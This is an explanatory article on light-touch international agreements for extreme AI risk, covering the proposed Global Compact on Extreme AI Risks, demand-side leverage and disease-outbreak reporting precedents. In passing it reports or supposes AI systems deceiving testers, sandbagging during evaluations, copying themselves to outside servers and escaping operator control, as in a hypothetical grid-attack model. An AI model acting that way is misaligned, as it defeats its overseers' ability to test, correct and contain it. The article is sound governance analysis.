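# International frameworks for extreme AI risk: shared definitions, minimum safeguards and collective response

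## What a light-touch agreement on extreme AI risk is

In a light-touch agreement on extreme AI risk, states agree on a few matters concerning the most capable AI models and leave all other AI rules to each country. They agree which dangers count as extreme, the minimum precautions every developer of such a model must take, and what governments will do together when something goes wrong. An extreme risk here is a danger from AI that could kill or harm people on a very large scale, cross borders, and be hard or impossible to reverse. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, launched one such proposal, the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) in July 2026; GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes the event.

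### Frontier models and their dangers

The models in question are general-purpose. They can write software, analyse data, plan and operate other programs, whereas older AI systems did a single job. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers make them by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units. A training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the model makes a mistake. These strengths, called the model's weights, can be stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model.

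A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) reserved the closest scrutiny for "the few most powerful systems", arguing that these would have the most hazardous and least predictable abilities. Lawmakers want a firmer definition, and several have chosen a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. This computation is counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer).

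Few organisations can afford to work at this level. Bengio, Clare and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States accounts for 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025, China for 30 and South Korea for 5, while Britain, France and Canada have one each. Companies made over 90% of the models, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone made 42. The research group Epoch AI picks the list by hand, and "notable" is a looser test than "frontier", so the true frontier is probably narrower still. The hardware is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An agreement between those two states alone would reach most of the developers that matter, and an agreement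 that lacked either state would leave out many of them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists three dangers that frontier developers usually test for: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophe at something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order. Even an attack that shut down one region's hospitals for a month might fall short of that threshold.

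The cyber danger has grown fastest. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of several government bodies that test advanced models, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. With its safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

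### Why one country's rules are not enough

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments declared that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this line in arguing that states have a legal duty to act. The risks cross borders because a pathogen travels with the people it infects, and an attack over the internet can start in one country and hit another. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*), even though the companies were trying to be careful.

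Harm that spreads through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is the hardest to deal with. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by November the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed partly to cheap and capable open models. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting nothing new. This is evidence about how harm spreads, but it doesn't show whether extreme harm will spread the same way.

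In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned against reading that as a forecast, since the newest closed models had just made a large jump. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises an October measurement that used a newer open model and put the gap at six to seven months. On these figures, a government that makes its own developers restrict access to a dangerous cyber ability can expect open-weight models to match it in around half a year, unless the countries where open-weight developers work ask for similar restrictions.

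Countries also have an economic incentive to take too few precautions. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) treats safety as a public good, like clean air: nobody can be excluded from it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Everyone benefits from a precaution, but whoever takes it bears the whole cost. If a precaution costs one country 10 and reduces expected losses by 4 in each of five countries, including its own, the total benefit is 20. But the country paying 10 gets back only 4, so it does not take the precaution. Companies face the same incentive, along with pressure from competitors.

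People often conflate this free-rider argument with a different one. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on. Deflecting an asteroid needs a "single best effort", because one capable country is enough. With "weakest link" goods, everyone is only as protected as the least careful party allows, as when each village maintains its own stretch of a sea wall. Protection against the release of a dangerous open-weight model looks much closer to a weakest-link good.

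The difference affects what an agreement has to do. With a sea wall, a village that neglects its stretch floods itself too, so it has less to gain from cheating. It worries instead that it will pay for a high wall while its neighbour builds a low one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same fear among AI developers and governments, which may favour stronger safeguards but hold back from adopting them because they expect to lose ground to others who move faster. An agreement can assure each party that the others will match it, provided there is verification, a way for each party to check that the rest keep their promises.

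A decent objection is that, with so much of the field in one country, that country could perhaps protect everyone by acting alone. Blomquist and colleagues think a great power might supply AI safety this way, by enforcing standards that mainly serve itself. It would then be what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", one with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. But Blomquist and colleagues expect uncoordinated moves by great powers to feed a race, which reduces the benefit. American rules also do not bind the makers of China's 30 notable models, however much computing power America has.

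### The three parts, and why each needs the others

Shared definitions specify which extreme risks and which models the agreement covers. Fuller versions also set a risk threshold, a level of expected or possible harm above which a developer may not build or release a model without further safeguards. Minimum safeguards are the precautions that every party requires of developers of covered models, though each party may require more. The first is usually pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Collective response is how states have agreed to warn one another, share information and act after a serious incident. A serious incident is an event involving an AI model that causes or nearly causes grave harm and that a rule requires someone to report.

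In a hypothetical case, a company in country A trains a model that can break into the controls of a power grid. During a test, a copy of the model gets onto servers in country B, and the company cannot stop it from running there.

Suppose countries A and B have safeguards and an emergency line between them, but no common definitions. A's law treats an AI event as extreme only once people have died, so its company never tested whether the model could escape. When B's officials call about a loss of control, A tells them it has nothing to report. If the countries instead have common definitions and the emergency line but no safeguards, both governments recognise the danger at once. This hardly helps, because A never required testing or protection of the model's weights. The first sign of trouble is a blackout, and by then copies of the model have spread widely. If they have definitions and safeguards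 but no agreed response, tests may still miss the danger and the model may escape. A's officials know within the hour, but they have no duty to tell anyone and spend two days arguing about whether they should. B discovers the intrusion without A's help and mistakes it for an attack by A.

The last of these gaps is closest to the current situation, judging by *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). Developers' own safety policies are fairly strong on prevention, with tests and rules for withholding a model, but contain very little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha still regards prevention as the better investment against the very worst outcomes. But even precautions that work 99% of the time will eventually let something through, so these groups should start discussing their response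 before that happens.

Mengesha also cites laboratory games about climate change in which players contribute to a common fund to keep the group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players do not know where the threshold lies, or what crossing it would do, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Each expects the others to hold back. With a shared definition of extreme AI risk, each state can know at what point the others have promised to act. That removes at least one uncertainty, though where the real danger begins remains a hard scientific question.

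Nuclear safety has a common vocabulary that AI lacks. The International Atomic Energy Agency's event scale lets officials in any country understand how serious an accident is without first arguing over terms, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes it as the model for internationally recognised categories of AI risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes starting with a shared vocabulary, then setting comparable criteria for testing, and then linking checks on commitments to incident response. This order is sensible, but AI incidents will be harder to classify than nuclear accidents. For example, a model that copied itself to outside servers and then did little else, a case similar to one of Mengesha's, has no obvious place on a scale.

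### Interoperable or identical, binding or voluntary, narrow or broad

Harmonisation means making national rules the same, while interoperability lets the rules differ but allows tests, reports and risk categories made under one set to be used under another. Diplomats blur the two. For example, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists a move towards a "harmonized, interoperable framework" for protecting children from AI harms among the commitments from one 2026 summit.

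A light-touch agreement aims mainly for interoperability. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and neither country had to change its law for both to use the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere but does require attention to the gaps between countries' rules. Some harmonisation is still unavoidable, because countries need the same or nearly the same definitions, and the minimum safeguards must apply to all of them.

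A binding commitment creates a legal duty, unlike a voluntary one, and the distinction applies to both states and companies. States can make each other a political promise with no legal force, then each write it into domestic law that binds companies. Most risk management by companies was still voluntary in early 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions that had begun to make such practices legal requirements. Mengesha thinks openness about what each party would do in a crisis might improve coordination substantially even without legal commitment, but worries about "cheap talk", promises that are easy to make and that nobody expects to be kept. One of Mengesha's remedies is a bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act when its own declared trigger is met. Whether others can check a promise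 may well matter more than whether it is legally binding.

A light-touch agreement is narrower than general AI regulation. It leaves out privacy, bias, copyright, consumer protection and other issues on which countries differ for reasons of their own. It is also less restrictive than treaties that would stop development of the most advanced systems until someone can show them to be safe. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, places the options on a scale: no international rules for low-risk AI, common standards and licences for riskier systems, a single joint laboratory for very risky ones, and a ban on the most extreme until adequate safety measures exist. A light-touch agreement falls in the middle of this scale. It assumes that precautions can reduce the risk from frontier models to a tolerable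 level, and people who doubt that have good reason to find it inadequate.

The argument for starting narrow is partly historical. States "almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive governance regime" for a new technology, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. It cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where cooperation began with practical risk reduction and grew from there. These are good precedents, but Mengesha points out that those regimes built up trust over decades, and that accidents usually pushed them along. An AI agreement would have to work before an accident happens, and probably without decades to build trust.

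Proposals, laws and declarations in this area use similar language for quite different undertakings. Four questions bring the differences out:

- Coverage: what counts as an extreme risk, and which models fall under the rules?
- Safeguards: what must developers do, and does anyone check?
- Response: what happens after an incident, who must tell whom, and how fast?
- Membership: which states or companies joined, and what did they get out of it?

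## The proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, and his team set out their version of a light-touch agreement in a 90-page report, *The Essential Convergence*. According to the advance publicity, ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, they looked at what governments already do in the two leading AI powers, the EU and five other countries (India, Brazil, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa). They concluded that these very different systems were adopting compatible precautions against the same few dangers. The Global Compact would turn that overlap into an agreement.

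ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch in Geneva, reported that the heads of the Red Cross federation, the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons offered support there, as did representatives of African governments. None of these backers has authority over a frontier AI developer.

### Four dangers and a band of computing power

Waslekar's team name four categories of extreme risk:

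- **Cyberattack.** Models could find weaknesses in software and run attacks in several stages without human help. The team worry especially about AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and help commanders respond, because it leaves them less time to catch a mistake.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The team cite evidence that non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality.
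- **Large-scale manipulation.** Influence campaigns run with AI could distort elections and weaken public trust.
- **Irreversible loss of control.** A highly autonomous system might copy itself, acquire resources, deceive its testers or improve itself without supervision. Researchers have already seen models underperform on purpose during tests, which they call sandbagging.

Waslekar proposes that the Compact cover models above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the lower figure, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months. A Forbes article about the report, republished by GCSP, adds a second condition, demonstrated capability well beyond the prior state of the art. It also calls for regular review, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved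 every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and soon afterwards a developer could build an equally capable model below the threshold.

The second condition would exclude some dangerous models if a model has to meet both. Suppose a company releases a model that can help design a pathogen, and six months later a rival matches it with an open-weight model trained on just as much compute. The rules would not cover the rival's model because it is not beyond the prior state of the art, even though it is more dangerous than the first because nobody can recall it. States could avoid this by measuring capability against a fixed baseline, such as the best models of mid-2026, or by covering any model that meets either condition.

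### Testing, reporting and the five pillars

Developers would have to test covered models for the four dangers before release. According to the Forbes article, governments would classify some evaluations and scientists would standardise others for general use, but it does not specify who would do the testing. Waslekar said at the launch that countries still "need to explore common standards for deployment and testing". So he sees agreement among governments that testing should happen, but they have yet to settle what result should stop a release.

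After release, companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report* describes this reporting as mandatory. Waslekar also wants countries to keep a register of dangerous incidents. The Forbes article suggests six kinds: theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failure of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Most of these are clear enough, but "behaviour outside intended limits" could cover almost any chatbot error.

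In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the wording matters. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs escalation and tested them on ten incidents, some real and some constructed. Certain ways of writing such criteria systematically caused incidents to be missed, and the criteria worked only where other prerequisites, starting with definitions, were already in place.

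The 72-hour time limit is also a compromise. It gives a company a fair chance to find out what happened, but it is slow as a warning, given that GPT-6.2 Astra needed about five hours to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. The article defends the limit by comparison with aviation, nuclear power and public health, which it says did not wait for treaties. This is wrong about nuclear power at least, where states' duty to notify one another of accidents rests on a convention they adopted after Chernobyl.

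Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) gives the five pillars of the Compact:

1. An international accord on Extreme AI Risks, which defines unacceptable uses. These include AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI capable of irreversible loss of human control.
2. A Global Extreme AI Risk Protocol, with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks.
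3. An International AI Incident Reporting Exchange. It would take in near misses, newly found vulnerabilities and red-team findings (the results of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as well as actual failures.
4. A Multilateral AI Risk Insurance Facility, whose insurers would demand rigorous safety standards before covering high-risk systems.
5. A two-key launch system for the most dangerous scientific models, under which both the developer and an independent overseer must approve a release.

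The third pillar is probably the easiest to accept, since a state gives up little by describing a near miss and gains a good deal from hearing about others. The two-key system is much harder to accept because requiring outside approval before a developer can release a model is in effect mandatory licensing. The American executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing, although the Forbes article counts the order as evidence of convergence. The United States could accept voluntary testing and still refuse the two-key system.

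Waslekar's team expect insurers to push developers towards safety, but American insurers have mostly been trying to avoid covering AI. State commissioners approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle extreme AI risk, and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. A facility backed by many governments could carry more risk than a private insurer, but those governments would then be paying for disasters that foreign developers cause, and would want a say over the developers' precautions.

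### Demand-side governance

Waslekar's team use the term "supply-side governance" for rules that apply to the people who build AI, such as those on testing and release. They see two weaknesses in this approach: it depends on the few states where developers work, and models still reach other countries through open weights, cloud services and applications.

They would add demand-side governance, in which importing countries set safety conditions for AI in their own markets. A government could require a certificate before a model goes on sale, buy only certified systems for its ministries and hospitals, oblige banks to insure against AI failures, or set safety conditions for data centres. Developers that want to sell in those markets would have to meet the conditions, even if their own governments impose none. At the launch, the panel also discussed minerals as a bargaining tool.

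Demand-side rules should work well against harm that occurs where people use the model. A hospital can protect its patients by refusing an untested diagnostic system, but a country that bans a model capable of designing pathogens gets little protection from a pathogen that someone designs with it abroad. To reduce extreme risk, importers have to change what developers do everywhere, so they need a market that developers are unwilling to lose. Open-weight models weaken demand-side rules, as they do supply-side ones, because procurement policies don't stop criminals from downloading the models.

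Waslekar's team cite South Africa as one of the countries with market power. A few months before the launch, Adams (2026) argued in detail in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* that the country was wasting its position. South Africa holds about 88% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which are used in parts of the supply chain for chips and data centres. It also has Africa's largest data-centre market, and American and Chinese companies are competing for it. Microsoft planned to spend another 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) on cloud and AI infrastructure there by the end of 2027. Huawei, which runs three data centres in the country, was pitching the Chinese model DeepSeek to African executives, bundled with its own cloud services and reportedly over 90% cheaper in some cases.

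Adams wants minimum terms for any foreign computing investment above 500 million rand. Microsoft's planned investment is more than ten times that size. Under those terms, the company would have to protect model weights in its data centres, log how customers used the machines, check that those customers met safety standards, and cut off any that did not. To support the Compact, the government could also bar frontier models from state contracts until their developers show test results for the four dangers. If either Microsoft or Huawei refused, the other could take the business, so each has a reason to accept as long as the government holds both to the same terms.

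South Africa's metals give it less leverage than Adams's 88% figure suggests, because that figure measures reserves, not refining. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, power over minerals comes from near-monopolies on refining, which states exercise by granting or refusing export licences. An export ban would also hurt South Africa's own mines and platinum buyers who have nothing to do with AI.

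South Africa has not tried any of this. Three days after Adams's article appeared, the communications minister withdrew the draft policy because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). The government then decided to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy (van Rooyen, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*, 2026). That will make it harder to present foreign companies with a single set of terms. The new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026).

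### Whether importing states could act together

A developer can pull out of one mid-sized market. Suppose certification costs a developer $100 million, and three countries are each worth $40 million to it in profit. If only one country demands certification, the developer leaves. If all three demand it, they are worth $120 million together, so the developer complies. But the developer can also offer one of them a discount or early access in exchange for dropping the demand. The other two are worth only $80 million together, which is less than certification costs, so the arrangement collapses.

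Middle powers have good reasons to take such an offer. Chatham House says the most coherent route for many of them is deliberate alignment with either the United States or China, because it brings guaranteed access, security and lower costs. ORF Middle East finds that countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria have the largest and fastest-growing groups of AI users, but calls the resulting leverage "substantial but largely unrealised".

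Supplier states can also apply pressure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that an export-control directive in 2026 cut foreign customers off from certain frontier models within days, and that trusted partners then got exemptions. It warns that states may have to accept conditions, such as limits on technology cooperation with China, to keep their access. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht expects the United States to apply similar pressure through trade and security if middle powers try to build a frontier model together, and thinks only a committed bloc could hope to resist. A bloc that made demands of American developers would probably face the same pressure.

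Waslekar's team say that these forms of leverage could help establish global norms "when coordinated", but coordination is the difficult part. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* more specifically proposes binding and reciprocal procurement, concentrated in critical sectors such as health care and telecommunications, where security and control matter more than price. If each country's purchases depended on the others keeping the same rules, a discount offered to one country would have to outweigh what that country lost from its partners.

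Importing countries could also gain influence without a bloc, though more slowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites practitioners who regard coordination failures as structural but expect "convergence through practice", as voluntary commitments become shared assessments and market expectations. If Brazil accepted a certificate issued in India, a developer could satisfy both countries with one test, and neither country would have to threaten anyone. This seems more likely than a bloc to give importers influence, though it would do little against a developer determined not to test.

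### Stauffacher's three layers

Daniel Stauffacher of ICT4Peace proposed a different division of labour in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), published in the same month as the launch. The paper takes the post-2008 rules for the largest banks as its model because they left most banking regulation to each country. It proposes a narrow binding core for extreme risks, a thicker layer of voluntary technical cooperation, and full national discretion over everything else. The core uses the same compute band as the Compact, also paired with demonstrated capability, and a UN scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals. Obligations would depend on what a system can do and would apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. Stauffacher thinks this neutrality makes them negotiable between rivals.

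The Compact and the three layers differ most over incidents. Waslekar's team make a reporting exchange with a mandatory deadline one of their five pillars, whereas Stauffacher puts common reporting formats and shared testing methods in the voluntary layer. States could start on the voluntary measures without waiting for a treaty. But under this approach, a government that learned of an escaped model would have no binding duty to warn its neighbours, and this is the part of an agreement that states most need to rely on.

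The Compact and Stauffacher also differ on procurement, which is one of the Compact's main levers but which Stauffacher leaves to national discretion. Under Stauffacher's approach, importing states would therefore not be obliged to one another to act together. Stauffacher offers them access to the technology as part of the same bargain as the safety obligations.

Stauffacher specifies precisely which models the binding core covers but is vague about what it requires. Stauffacher argues that no country's development suffers if it agrees to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country. That is true, but countries can easily agree to avoid a catastrophe. Disputes start when someone has to delay a profitable model because of a test result, and to handle such cases the core would need the kind of detail that the Compact's second and fifth pillars are meant to supply.

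### Whether mass manipulation belongs on the list

Accounts of the Compact differ in how they list the extreme risks. ICT4Peace's publicity names four categories in one paragraph and "two ultimate dangers" (AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control) in another. The Forbes article calls all four "ultimate". The unacceptable uses named in the first pillar match the two ultimate dangers, so perhaps states would test and report on four risks but prohibit only two. If so, states need to know this before they sign, because some serious cyber risks might not be prohibited. For example, a model that shut down a region's hospitals would clearly belong in the cyber category, but few lawyers would call it a weapon of mass destruction.

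Stauffacher gives a third list, which consists of loss of control and misuse of AI for "biological, cyber, or military harm". Stauffacher credits the list to Waslekar's report but leaves out manipulation, one of the report's four categories.

Waslekar's team groups its four risks together because all are hard to contain within borders, can escalate quickly and can spread between sectors. Influence campaigns fit that description. In *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026), Thomas Greminger, who directs GCSP, also counts disinformation among the most acute risks. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese security institute, lists large-scale disinformation, cyber operations and biological research as sources of cross-border instability. Manipulation could also make the other dangers worse, since people who no longer trust any source will be slow to follow instructions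 in a pandemic.

Other lists omit manipulation. Chin examines six commonly discussed catastrophic risks, including environmental and geopolitical ones, but not manipulation. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* asks the United States and China to seek common ground only on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. If an extreme risk has to be hard or impossible to reverse, manipulation is a doubtful case, because societies have recovered from propaganda before.

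The more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as manipulation. Testers can check whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, and almost every government will agree that it should not. But whether a political message is manipulation or ordinary persuasion depends on who is judging, and a government could use a treaty against manipulation to silence its critics. Stauffacher's proposal avoids this by leaving content rules to each state. A narrower definition might also help. For instance, if it covered only covert campaigns in which AI agents pose as citizens of another country, nobody would have to judge the content of the messages. But governments run influence campaigns themselves, so they would be restricting their own agencies as well as developers. Manipulation fits better in a voluntary layer, where laboratories can measure how persuasive models are and share the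 results, because including it in the binding core could stop governments from agreeing to that core.

### Common wording and real agreement

Waslekar's argument depends on governments already converging, and much of the evidence for this is that they use similar terms. The Forbes article cites laws in Brazil and South Korea, guidance from the EU and India, American bills, and frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates. These differ greatly in legal force. One of the American bills is a discussion draft, and the Emirati framework belongs to a company, G42. Waslekar's team accepts that perceptions of risk vary with how far a country has developed and commercialised AI. Two governments can both use the term "loss of control" and expect quite different things from a developer.

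Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the lab's results resembled Anthropic's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Similar test results from two countries are better evidence than a shared phrase, but they do not commit either government to act.

Chatham House (2026) is much more pessimistic. It describes a "fundamental misalignment" in which the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation, and allies and rivals disagree over basic facts. It argues that better summits and clearer principles cannot fix this, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. Greminger answers such doubts by noting that states with opposed world views have recently agreed a UN convention on cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*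 (2026), which Greminger wrote a month after the launch, adds older examples such as the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. Greminger thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate.

Fear of a danger may be enough to start talks, but a state can still refuse to slow down if it expects its rival to carry on. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats a shared understanding of risk as something the two countries still have to build, through regular exchanges about how they assess and reduce it. Red lines and limits on release might follow once they trust each other more. On that view, states should start with the Compact's testing standards and reporting exchange, and leave the accord Waslekar lists first until later.

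## Two existing regimes of this kind, for disease outbreaks and large banks

Governments already run two regimes that have all three parts of a light-touch agreement. The International Health Regulations commit almost every state to report dangerous outbreaks and maintain the ability to detect them. The second regime requires the world's most important banks to hold extra capital and prepare for their own failure. Advocates of AI rules often cite such precedents. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) points to infectious disease as a global risk that states have governed before, and Stauffacher models an entire AI proposal on the bank rules. Both regimes have been severely tested since 2023, with mixed results.

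### The four questions that trigger a report

The health regulations date from 2005. The World Health Organization's circular *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text with its latest changes. Officials have to decide whether to warn other countries before they know what they are dealing with, a problem that also arises with AI. Annex 2 of the regulations is a flow chart for making that decision.

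A state must report any case of four diseases without first working through the four questions: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and influenza caused by a new subtype. For a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through the questions. They must do the same for any other event that might concern other countries, including a cluster of illness with no known cause.

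1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. The annex breaks each question into simpler ones. For instance, cases among health workers suggest a serious impact, and an unknown cause makes an event unusual.

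Countries can apply this test before anyone has a diagnosis. On 5 May 2026, WHO learned that an unknown disease was killing people, including health workers, in the Mongbwalu area of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). A laboratory in Kinshasa did not confirm Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, until ten days later, according to PAHO's *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) related to Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026). But for an unexplained illness with many deaths, the answer to the first two questions is already yes, so the DRC did not need the laboratory result to know that it had to report.

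National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours from that assessment to notify WHO. The total of 72 hours is the same as the Global Compact proposes for AI companies, but it is counted only from when a report reaches national level. Getting approval also takes up some of this time. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the office that deals with WHO must get the health department's approval before it reports a confirmed case of a listed disease.

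WHO can use reports from other sources without waiting for the government concerned. It can ask the state to verify them, and the state must reply within 24 hours. If the state then turns down WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. In return for prompt reporting, WHO normally keeps the details from other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found evidence that the outbreak is likely to escape control.

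### What states must build, and who declares an emergency

A country can report an outbreak only if it can detect it, so the regulations also require minimum "core capacities". Local health services must be able to notice more illness or death than expected for the time and place, report it, and begin control measures at once. Regional services must be able to confirm what is happening and pass on anything urgent. At national level, a state needs laboratories, specialist staff, an emergency plan and an office that WHO can reach at any hour. It also needs medical services and inspectors at designated ports and airports.

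States have five years to build all this and can obtain two extensions of up to two years each, for a maximum of nine years. They assess their own progress.

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". To qualify, it must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the country where the outbreak is happening. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the question goes to a committee of experts. The country can argue its case there but cannot delay the meeting, and the Director-General makes the final decision. A declaration allows WHO to recommend measures to all states. These recommendations are not binding and lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

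In 2026 this procedure moved quickly. The DRC declared the outbreak on 15 May, and the Director-General declared an international emergency two days later, after consulting the DRC and Uganda but before the expert committee met. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons, including two cases in Uganda's capital with no apparent link to each other. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that formal recommendations followed on 22 May.

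### Late detection and the punishment for reporting

By then the virus had spread extensively and uncontrolled, which the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention blamed on a "four-week detection delay", according to *WHO Declares DRC Ebola Outbreak a Public Health Emergency* (Cullinan, 2026). A 24-hour limit on notification could not have shortened that delay, because it binds national officials, who did not yet have a report to assess. The minimum safeguards failed at the local level, in an area where armed conflict was already disrupting health services.

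Local conditions also shaped what happened after the declaration, and outbreaks of the same virus went very differently in neighbouring Uganda and the DRC. When the expert committee met again on 18 August, Uganda had found no new cases for a month, while the DRC had reported about 5,000. Modelling suggested that the true number of infections could be three or four times higher, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 2 December the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths. Health workers were following up 79 to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists insecurity and a shortage of resources among the reasons. The comparison is imperfect because Uganda's outbreak began with travellers from the DRC, which made its task easier. States promise under the regulations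 to help one another only "to the extent possible", and a declaration does not oblige any of them to send money or staff.

Countries that report outbreaks can still face travel restrictions, even when WHO advises against them. In May, WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade, because people would then cross at unmonitored points and the local economy would suffer. The United States nevertheless placed strict limits on official travel to western Uganda and discouraged its employees from making personal trips there. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, visited Kampala in June and called the travel restrictions on Uganda unnecessary, noting that the country was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Uganda had itself closed its border with the DRC, and The Jerusalem Post reports that Tedros asked it to reconsider.

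The regulations do little to prevent this. A state may go further than WHO recommends if no less restrictive measure would reasonably achieve the same protection. If the measure significantly interferes with travel or trade, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. WHO can then ask the state to reconsider but cannot force it to. The country that reported the outbreak loses tourists and trade straight away. An official who answers yes to the fourth question in Annex 2 is predicting that other countries will respond to the report with restrictions. A government that expects this has a motive to spend longer on its assessment.

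### The 2024 amendments and the American refusal

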